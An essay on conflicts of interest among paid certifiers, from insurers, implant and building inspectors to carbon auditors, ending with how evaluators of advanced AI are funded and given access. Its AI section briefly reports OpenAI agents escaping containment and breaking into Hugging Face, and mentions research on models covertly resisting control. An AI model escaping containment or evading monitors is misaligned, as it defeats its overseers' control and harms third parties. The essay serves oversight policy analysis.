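Insurers had reasons to hesitate too. Enron's shares lost more than $60 billion, so even a $500 million policy would have covered less than 1% of its shareholders' losses. The insurer would therefore have had far less reason than the shareholders to pay for a stricter audit. Accounting frauds also tend to surface together when a boom ends, so insurers could face many large claims at once.

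Most large companies already buy a similar product, directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders successfully sue over matters such as false accounts. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers often did little to restrain misconduct. But the company's managers buy this insurance, and the insurer doesn't hire the auditor. Ronen's plan would have had the insurer hire the auditor and given shareholders a vote on the coverage, so the failure of directors' insurance doesn't prove that his plan would have failed.

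### Competition and disasters that come late

A firm can shop for a lenient insurer much as it can for a lenient laboratory. If it takes the lowest of three quotes, it will tend to choose the insurer that has most underestimated its risk, just as the highest of three inspectors' scores tends to be too high. Unlike a lenient laboratory, the insurer loses money when it makes this mistake. Experienced insurers therefore learn to add a margin to their quotes, and they learn fastest when claims are frequent.

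Competition also discourages insurers from making their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the savings from any accident it prevents, but this is true only until the policy comes up for renewal, often after a year. If an insurer spends $200,000 on making a factory safer and reduces expected claims by $60,000 a year, it needs more than three years to recover the money. A rival that spent nothing can offer the safer factory a lower premium after the first year.

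Boiler insurers faced some of this pressure. Hartford had no American competitor until 1883, when the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company opened. It went out of business after what Fitch calls a "brief and somewhat erratic career", though he doesn't explain why. By about 1916, thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance, and premiums had fallen from between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured to an average of less than 1%. Fitch warned that any large saving on inspections risked a much larger increase in losses. But a careless boiler insurer could expect some claims fairly soon.

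Rare disasters give less warning. In the policy-limit example, a careful insurer has costs of $10 million a year, half for the inspection and half for expected claims. A rival could skip the inspection, persuade itself that the risk was lower than it was, and charge $7 million. It would lose $3 million a year on average, because its expected claims would be $10 million a year. But with a 1% annual risk, it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident. It would then have collected $70 million and paid no claims, while the careful insurer would have lost the customer and perhaps closed.

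If the accident happens, the cheap insurer owes $1 billion. If it has only $300 million, the remaining $700 million of cover is worthless. Regulators try to prevent this by making insurers hold capital. European rules require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they may not make an insurer prepare for an accident expected once in 500 years. The managers who sold the policy may also have retired long before anyone makes a claim. Asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, led to lawsuits decades later. According to *An essay on liability insurance and accident compensation*, most kinds of liability insurance have lost money in most markets at most times, which suggests that insurers often charge too little even for more ordinary risks.

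Insurers also don't charge for dangers they haven't thought of, or send anyone to look for them. Trout finds that insurers price recognised risks fairly well, even with few past losses to learn from, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid lockdowns caught many of them unprepared. Affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared after the 2001 attacks until the government intervened.

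Having a single insurer or pool cover a whole industry can reduce competitive pressure. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that covers nuclear power stations, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the stations and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. A power company can't threaten to take the required cover to a more lenient competitor, and the pool can keep the benefits of any safety work it pays for. But the pool has less reason to keep its prices low, and its losses are still capped by the policy limit.

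## What happened when certifiers took over public duties

Some governments accept a private certificate in place of an official inspection. If the certifier misses something dangerous, the people harmed have usually never dealt with the certifier. They depend on courts, regulators and public inquiries to establish what went wrong and who should pay.

### Breast implants with valid certificates

To sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national government has approved for the work. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) notes. TÜV Rheinland is one of the companies descended from Germany's boiler associations.

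PIP had approval to fill its implants with medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil, but it filled many with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it sent its own inspectors. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

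TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed in 2017. It ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules.

France's highest court applied this test in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that TÜV's side claimed to have checked PIP's records of raw materials, and the court held that it should then have investigated further. Further investigation might have shown that PIP was buying far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold. If an implant holds 300 grams of gel, for example, 100,000 implants need 30 tonnes, so invoices for only 10 tonnes would have exposed the fraud without any laboratory test.

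The women had no contract with TÜV, so they had to persuade the courts that it owed them a duty. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, and the highest court threw out that ruling in 2018. The Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, but dismissed many claims, including all those over implants from before September 2006. Appeal courts elsewhere had decided differently, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The highest court therefore had to rule again in May 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light.

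French courts also convicted PIP's executives and recognised TÜV as a victim of their fraud, as Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) reports. TÜV could still have been negligent, because a firm can deceive an inspector who ought to have noticed. Compensating all 400,000 women at the Toulon rate would have cost about $1.3 billion. A certifier that expected to pay that much would have had a strong reason to check the invoices, but only a small fraction of the women sued, and nobody could predict what the courts would decide.

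The case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). The 2017 regulation required notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, they also had to compare the quantities of materials with the number of finished products where appropriate. A manufacturer had to disclose whether another notified body had refused it, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one, but it still chose and paid its own certifier. In the kettle example's terms, the reform raised p, the chance of discovery, but did much less to reduce q, the added risk of losing a client after a fail.

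### A "superior" peanut plant

American food companies often rely on private audits of their suppliers. In 2008 an auditing firm rated a Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) plant "superior", shortly before PCA's products caused a nationwide salmonella outbreak. PCA had hired and paid the auditor, although large customers such as Kellogg relied on the result. The outbreak killed nine people and, by Lytton's account, sickened more than 22,000. Health officials confirmed only 714 cases, but most people with salmonella never get tested. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents, holes in roofs and stagnant water at two of PCA's plants.

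Documents that a congressional committee released in 2009 show that Nestlé sent its own staff to inspect PCA in 2002 and 2006, and both times decided not to buy from it. Nestlé could be harmed if it wrongly passed the plant and, unlike an auditor paid by the plant, had no fee to lose by failing it. The inspections took place years before the outbreak, so they can't prove that Nestlé's staff would have failed the plant in 2008, but they suggest that PCA's problems were visible to an inspector who wanted to find them.

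PCA's own tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. The company shipped the products anyway, and no law required it to report the results. Georgia, where the plant stood, passed such a law in 2009. PCA went bankrupt. In 2015 a court sentenced its chief executive to 28 years in prison, but prosecutors did not charge the auditor.

### Builders who choose their inspector

Since the 1980s, builders and property owners in England have been able to choose a private inspector instead of the council's, and they pay whichever they choose. The National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes, was at first the only private inspector. About 80 private firms now compete with almost 250 council departments, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026). The government set up this panel on the advice of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which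 investigated the London fire that killed 72 people in June 2017.

The Inquiry reported in 2024 that private inspectors' need to win and keep clients conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils that competed with them for work had a similar conflict. According to the law firm Beale & Co, the Inquiry also found that NHBC had failed to keep its inspections free from commercial pressure. The panel heard the argument that warranties and inspections should be sold together because an insurer that may have to repair a badly built house has a reason to inspect it strictly. It also heard that some firms use the warranty fee to subsidise a cheap inspection. NHBC's example suggests that the risk of later claims doesn't cancel the pressure to win customers.

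Kensington and Chelsea council, not a private inspector, approved the work on Grenfell Tower, which the council also owned. The Inquiry found that the council's inspectors had not properly examined the design or the choice of cladding. The fire is therefore poor evidence that England would have been safer with only public inspectors. In 2023 the council, along with manufacturers, contractors and government bodies, agreed a settlement with about 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents, reportedly worth £150 million.

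The panel collected better evidence about private inspectors, though it relied on testimony and did not measure how many defects each kind of inspector missed. Witnesses described houses and extensions that inspectors had visited only at completion, when they could no longer see structural faults. Private inspectors also can't order a builder to stop. To get formal action, they have to hand the job to the council, and the panel heard that some delay doing so to protect their relationship with the client. An inspector who insists on enforcement is certain to lose the current job, so q is close to 1 for that job.

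A 2022 law stopped builders from choosing their own inspector for tall residential blocks and other higher-risk buildings, and put a new state regulator in charge of those buildings. In May 2026 the panel proposed ending that choice for all other buildings too. Large public bodies would assign each job to a council or private inspector according to competence, capacity and risk, and would issue the completion certificates themselves. Standard fees would prevent firms from undercutting each other by making fewer visits.

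The government accepted the panel's principles, including that commercial incentives must not affect regulatory decisions, but promised only to analyse its recommendations further. The minister, Dixon (2026), said this would happen "at pace". Five months later, on 20 October, the government was still promising a full response "in due course", according to UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026). People building ordinary houses can still choose who inspects them. The government has some reason to be cautious, because the panel estimates that England is already about 2,000 inspectors short. The government has put £55 million into the workforce.

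In its October answer, the government also stressed that whoever carries out the work remains responsible for it, even after an inspector issues a final certificate. English courts have given homeowners little help against inspectors. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990), the House of Lords decided that a council that had approved a house's defective foundations did not have to compensate the homeowner for the house's lost value. In 2019 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by flat owners against a private inspector under the main statute on defective homes.

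### How kosher certifiers keep each other honest

Kosher certifiers also compete for the firms they inspect and depend on the fees those firms pay, yet Lytton considers them highly reliable. They used to be less so. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not, and trade and consumer groups put the share between 50% and 65%.

Part of the improvement came from a shift from fresh meat to packaged food. Kosher meat needs supervision from slaughter to sale, which is expensive, so a butcher could save a lot by cheating. A factory needs only periodic inspections and can spread their cost over hundreds of thousands of packets, so cheating saves it very little on each one.

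Customers also monitor kosher certification. About 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, but only 8% of them, just under a million people, are religious Jews. The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013) reports Lytton's view that this minority often finds mistakes and alerts the certifying agencies. For example, they notice when a product labelled dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient, or when a packet carries a counterfeit symbol. They also tell one another which certifiers to trust.

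Rival certifiers often have a reason to check factories that shoppers can't see inside. A biscuit, for example, contains ingredients that other agencies have certified. If one agency wrongly approves an emulsifier, every certified biscuit that contains it is also falsely certified, whichever agency approved the biscuit. Certifiers therefore watch the agencies they depend on, and since 1985 a trade association has helped them share warnings about poor work.

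After a scandal at Doheny, a Los Angeles meat seller, Doheny's certifier quickly lost some of its other accounts to a local rival, according to The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food*. The certifier then invited auditors from the Orthodox Union, the largest kosher agency, to check its work. A kosher symbol is worthless to a food company unless observant customers believe it, so competition gave the certifier a reason to show that its work was sound. Competition had the opposite effect on New York's garages because drivers only wanted a pass.

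The Orthodox Union certifies half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates about 500 suspicious uses of its symbol and acts on 50, or one for every 10,000 products. This figure comes from the agency and includes only the cases that reached its lawyers, so the true error rate could be much higher. Lytton finds the figures more credible because the agencies regularly publish their own mistakes, even though this does some harm to them and their clients.

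These conditions are hard to reproduce. Many kosher inspectors believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a grievous sin, and few auditors of peanut plants have a comparable reason to be careful. Even kosher agencies need some help from the state, because they rely on trademark law to stop companies from using their symbols without permission.

### Carbon credits that nobody can check

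A carbon credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. A project's developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must give approval before a registry will issue the credits. The largest registry, Verra, earns fees that depend on how many credits it issues.

Suppose a developer predicts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of forest without its project. Ten years later they have cleared 100, so the developer claims to have saved 900. If they would have cleared only 300 without the project, it saved 200 hectares, and the developer is selling four and a half times as many credits as it should. A satellite can measure the 100 hectares that loggers cleared, but nobody can measure how much they would have cleared without the project.

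In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors can't make carbon offset credits trustworthy. They report that most projects researchers have studied closely had greatly exaggerated their benefits, and that more than 80% of issued credits might not represent real emissions reductions. In a longer report, they examined 95 Verra projects whose benefits earlier research had found to be significantly overstated. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), they found that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active at the end of 2024 had been involved in these projects.

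In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that the researchers picked the 95 projects, out of 2,485 registered, because they knew them to be overstated. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how often auditors fail. If those were the only bad projects, an auditor that took on 50 at random would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one, even if it was more careful than its competitors. The 64% figure therefore can't show that most auditors are unusually lenient. But nobody has shown that the other 2,390 projects are sound, and researchers are unlikely to have looked closely at all the bad ones.

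Giles and Coglianese's stronger argument is about the audit work itself, which requires many judgments. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that she had counted more than 100 in a single audit. If 100 judgments each raised the total by 1%, and the increases compounded, the project would receive 2.7 times as many credits as it should. An auditor could make each judgment sincerely. Having the buyer pay the auditor would not remove the bias, because a buyer who mainly wants cheap credits gains from a larger number of them, as do the developer, auditor and registry.

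Giles and Coglianese therefore doubt that better rules for auditors would be enough. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a college could repeat the test at the same chimney, but a second carbon auditor would still have to guess what would have happened to the forest without the project. Assigning auditors should still help, since it would remove their reason to err in the developer's favour. The argument is a stronger objection to treating an audit as a guarantee than to changing who hires the auditor.

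A critic quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* replies that buyers no longer have to rely on a simple pass, because rating firms now grade the risk of each project. A grade expresses doubt better than a certificate does, but the raters, like the auditors, can't observe how much forest would have been lost without the project. Outside researchers uncovered most of the exaggeration, and Verra's usual penalty was to reject or suspend the project. No identifiable victim could sue the auditor, because the harm from the extra carbon dioxide is spread across the world.

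### What certifiers need from the state

| Function | Gap in these cases | What would help to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | American food auditors needed no licence, and TÜV kept its approval throughout PIP's fraud | Approval that depends on the quality of past inspections |
| Back-checks | TÜV never tested an implant | Surprise tests by someone with no client to protect |
| Liability to third parties | PIP's victims spent a decade in court, and English homeowners can seldom sue an inspector | A clear legal duty to people who rely on the certificate, and insurance to pay them |
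| Publication of results | PCA kept its salmonella tests to itself | A duty to report dangerous findings at once and to publish verdicts |
| Power to act on a failed inspection | Private inspectors in England can't stop unsafe work | An enforcer whom the builder can't replace |

Licensing accomplishes little without back-checks, because the licensing body won't know whose license to revoke. Liability can make up for some missing back-checks if victims can trace their injuries to a product, as they could with implants, but it does almost nothing for carbon credits. Liability also means that a certifier that might owe $1.3 billion over one client will charge more, and may turn away small firms with unfamiliar products, including good ones.

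Kosher agencies publish their own errors because their customers reward candour. Where customers never learn the inspector's name, publication probably has to be compulsory. The panel found that England's records don't reliably show how often inspectors visit, what they find or whether anyone acts on it, so even a well-informed buyer could not compare inspectors.

The panel also wants to let private inspectors order builders to stop work. Inspectors would then not have to hand over the job, but one who used the power might still lose the builder's next job. The power would work much better once someone other than the builder assigned the jobs.

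### State inspectors fail as well

Georgia's agriculture department had inspected PCA's plant repeatedly before the outbreak, partly under contract to the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and recorded only minor violations. The FDA itself had not inspected the plant since 2001. In Scotland, where councils do all building control, a wall collapsed at an Edinburgh primary school in January 2016. The city closed 17 schools after engineers found similar faults, which public inspectors had not caught. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) says that the English panel's concerns about conflicts of interest don't apply to Scotland. That may be true, but removing a conflict of interest doesn't make inspectors better at finding construction faults.

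Public inspectors can also be under pressure from the party they inspect. Kensington and Chelsea council's inspectors could not lose the Grenfell Tower work to a competitor, but the council owned the tower. Other councils needed fees from builders who could hire a private firm instead. The standard may also be too weak from the start if regulated firms dominate an agency's consultations, as Lytton reported of American rules on toxic air emissions.

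These failures are a good reason not to assume that a public inspector will do better than a private one. But certifiers still need the state, because a private firm can't give itself the power to close a factory or make a competitor's client hand over documents. The British government has also recognised the danger of giving one public body too many duties. Its *Progress report* says it refused to let its planned construction regulator certify building products because this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a product would be reluctant to announce that the product was dangerous.

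Having both private and government inspectors helps most if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of dangerous plants and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. If they see the same tidied-up plant and the same selected documents, both may miss nearly the same 20%. PCA got past a private auditor and the state of Georgia, neither of which had seen the company's positive salmonella tests. Federal investigators used an anti-bioterrorism law to obtain those records in January 2009.

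## How evaluators of advanced AI are chosen and paid

Evaluators of advanced AI are outside bodies that test a model or check its developer's safety practices. The developer controls the models, records and staff they need, so, like the inspectors of the peanut plant, they may not see what the company knows. Until recently, they mostly worked at the developer's invitation, shortly before it released a model.

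OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that worked on GPT-4, later denied that it had audited the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes such work as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement, and says it did not provide meaningful oversight.

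Evaluators have also had little time to test models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the head of policy at Palisade Research says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the lack of time, so readers can give the results less weight.

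Realistic tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to do its cyber testing responsibly. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

Even a long test before release can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a software company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Although Apollo is an evaluator that wants more access, its point about timing is hard to dispute.

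### Small organisations with different paymasters

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Commitments are promises that may cover several years, so METR's annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold.

Two METR employees and a third researcher reviewed the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. METR said it accepted no payment for this, according to CNBC, but OpenAI decided how long the reviewers could stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first let them work on-site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The reviewers had so much material to read that they gave much of the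 analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Vals AI is a commercial evaluator that builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will presumably want a return, so Vals will have a reason to please whoever pays it, whether that is AI developers or businesses choosing between models.

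Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates how models behave and builds tools for doing so. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for the field. These organisations are far smaller than the developers, which employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

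### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what they signed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them continuing access. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reports that they will have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

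Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict, according to NPR. Arthur Andersen also sold consulting to Enron, although research on whether consulting fees made auditors lenient has found mixed results. Accenture has a further reason to be lenient, because a harsh evaluation of Anthropic's models could reduce demand for the tools it promotes.

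OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's seven principles included time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's managers ignored a warning, because nobody can exploit such a finding.

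OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. "Alignment" means that a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
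| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment except computing costs |

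Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI supplies their devices and workspace and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

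Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. The board committee will receive the complete findings, so a problem that it takes seriously could be corrected. If the committee does nothing, the public may never learn about the problem.

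Apollo has somewhat different terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names.

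Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. For example, if an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo will need a record of it or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over evidence that could embarrass it. Apollo may publicly explain how such limits affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

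Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but has not settled the details.

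Anthropic pays Accenture and gives it access close to an employee's, while Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI and gets much less access. An outsider therefore can't judge an evaluator's independence from its fee alone. The comparison doesn't show that the fee bought the access, because different AI companies made the two arrangements.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

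Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals would make the remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

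OpenAI, which had fired three safety researchers, said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints at length, the company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged violation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

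Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has described the alleged breach only in general terms. Balesni and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, however, OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors, with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

The dispute matters to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what the company allows them to tell METR will probably say less, even about things the company would willingly share. Written rules on what staff may discuss would help both sides. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

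### Why an unpaid evaluator may still be lenient

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose something valuable if a developer stops cooperating. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it accepts no other payment from AI companies or their employees.

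An evaluator might raise $20 million a year from donors, $5 million of which depends on its access to one developer's unreleased models. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing that access by 20 percentage points would cost the evaluator $1 million a year on average, even though the developer has never paid it anything. Having a regulator assign the evaluator would remove most of this pressure, as it would for the kettle laboratory.

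Donors can also bias an evaluator. A donor who gives out of fear of AI may be more impressed by alarming reports, while one who owns shares in a developer may prefer reassuring ones. An organisation with many donors, none of whom can choose what it investigates, would have less reason to please any one of them.

Some of the strongest pressures on evaluators are personal. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. A former employee with $2 million of these shares would lose $100,000 if her report reduced their value by 5%. She might also hope to return to the company, probably for much higher pay than a nonprofit can offer. Neither conflict would appear in the evaluation organization's accounts.

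### Rules that would make evaluators more independent

In January 2026, AVERI's Miles Brundage and a large group of other researchers proposed a fuller system of audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it uses models internally, and not only the products it sells. They also want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence, and propose several ways to protect them from it.

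Under the proposals of Brundage and colleagues, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

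Standard terms would change practice at OpenAI, which has agreed different terms with different assessors. A developer that negotiates with each assessor separately can give the most access to the one it expects to be most lenient. A cooling-off period would reduce an evaluator's temptation to impress a future employer, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if she still owns the developer's shares. She would need to sell them or let a colleague evaluate that developer.

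OpenAI's November announcement also provides for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But a reader who learns from such a disclosure that an evaluator depends on a developer for access may not know how much to discount the evaluator's report, and may have no report from a more independent evaluator to read instead.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify:

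- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely more heavily on information from the company, and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for advanced AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
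- AAL-3 would let auditors take still less on trust, but is not yet technically and organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

An assessor who can interview only the employees OpenAI selects can't reach the highest level, no matter how honest the assessor is. More access doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since Arthur Andersen had one even though it could see far more of Enron than any outsider could.

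The paper also recommends a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American companies. This would provide a back-check, but the PCAOB's recent history shows how exposed such a body can be to the officials who approve its budget. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could gain from more demand for audits. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

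Nobody has settled who should decide what an auditor may publish. The paper proposes letting companies correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. An opinion column in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide which dangerous details to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any redactions. Under OpenAI's agreements, OpenAI itself requests the redactions.

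### Who is the buyer?

A bank that wants a model to answer customers' letters would suffer if a faulty model passed its tests, so it has good reason to pay for tests of whether the model is accurate and keeps customers' data private. The bank has much less reason to find out whether the model might attack a company it has no dealings with.

Assume a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $100 million a year. Ten thousand businesses use the model, and each expects to lose only $500 a year from its dangerous behaviour, or $5 million in total. A $20 million inspection that removed the danger would be well worth it for society. The customers wouldn't buy it even if they could prevent free riding, because it would cost four times what it saved them.

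Investors have more at stake, since a disaster could ruin the developer. But they also profit if the developer releases a model before its rivals, and the most they can lose is what they invested.

Governments buy AI systems for their own use, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits of these systems, especially for health and defence. Governments can also pay for inspections on the public's behalf. These two roles can conflict, because a defence ministry that badly wants a new system may not welcome a test that delays it.

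Many of the people at risk are not customers. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's agents during development, when customers had no finished product to inspect. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, testing funded by customers will tend to focus on the wrong models, because customers care most about the ones they can use. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

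Someone therefore has to buy inspections on behalf of people who are not customers. A government is the obvious candidate, though it could pay for the inspections without carrying them out.

### When a public body should do the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to be more involved where harm could spread to outsiders, risks were uncertain, safety claims were expensive to verify and auditors needed sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries with a few large firms. An agency can't expand quickly when demand rises, but this matters less if it has only a few companies to audit.

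Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which examine some of them. Private firms, overseen by the government, could run "black-box" tests, in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, and audit companies' governance and security.

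The researchers estimate that a public auditor in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, but call their figures rough. Their comparison describes what governments have done and doesn't directly measure which arrangement works best. If public bodies audit nuclear power stations for historical reasons, copying them won't necessarily make AI safer. The argument about sensitive information is more convincing, because a developer may be willing to show an official with a security clearance information that it wouldn't show a private evaluator, who may also work for its competitors.

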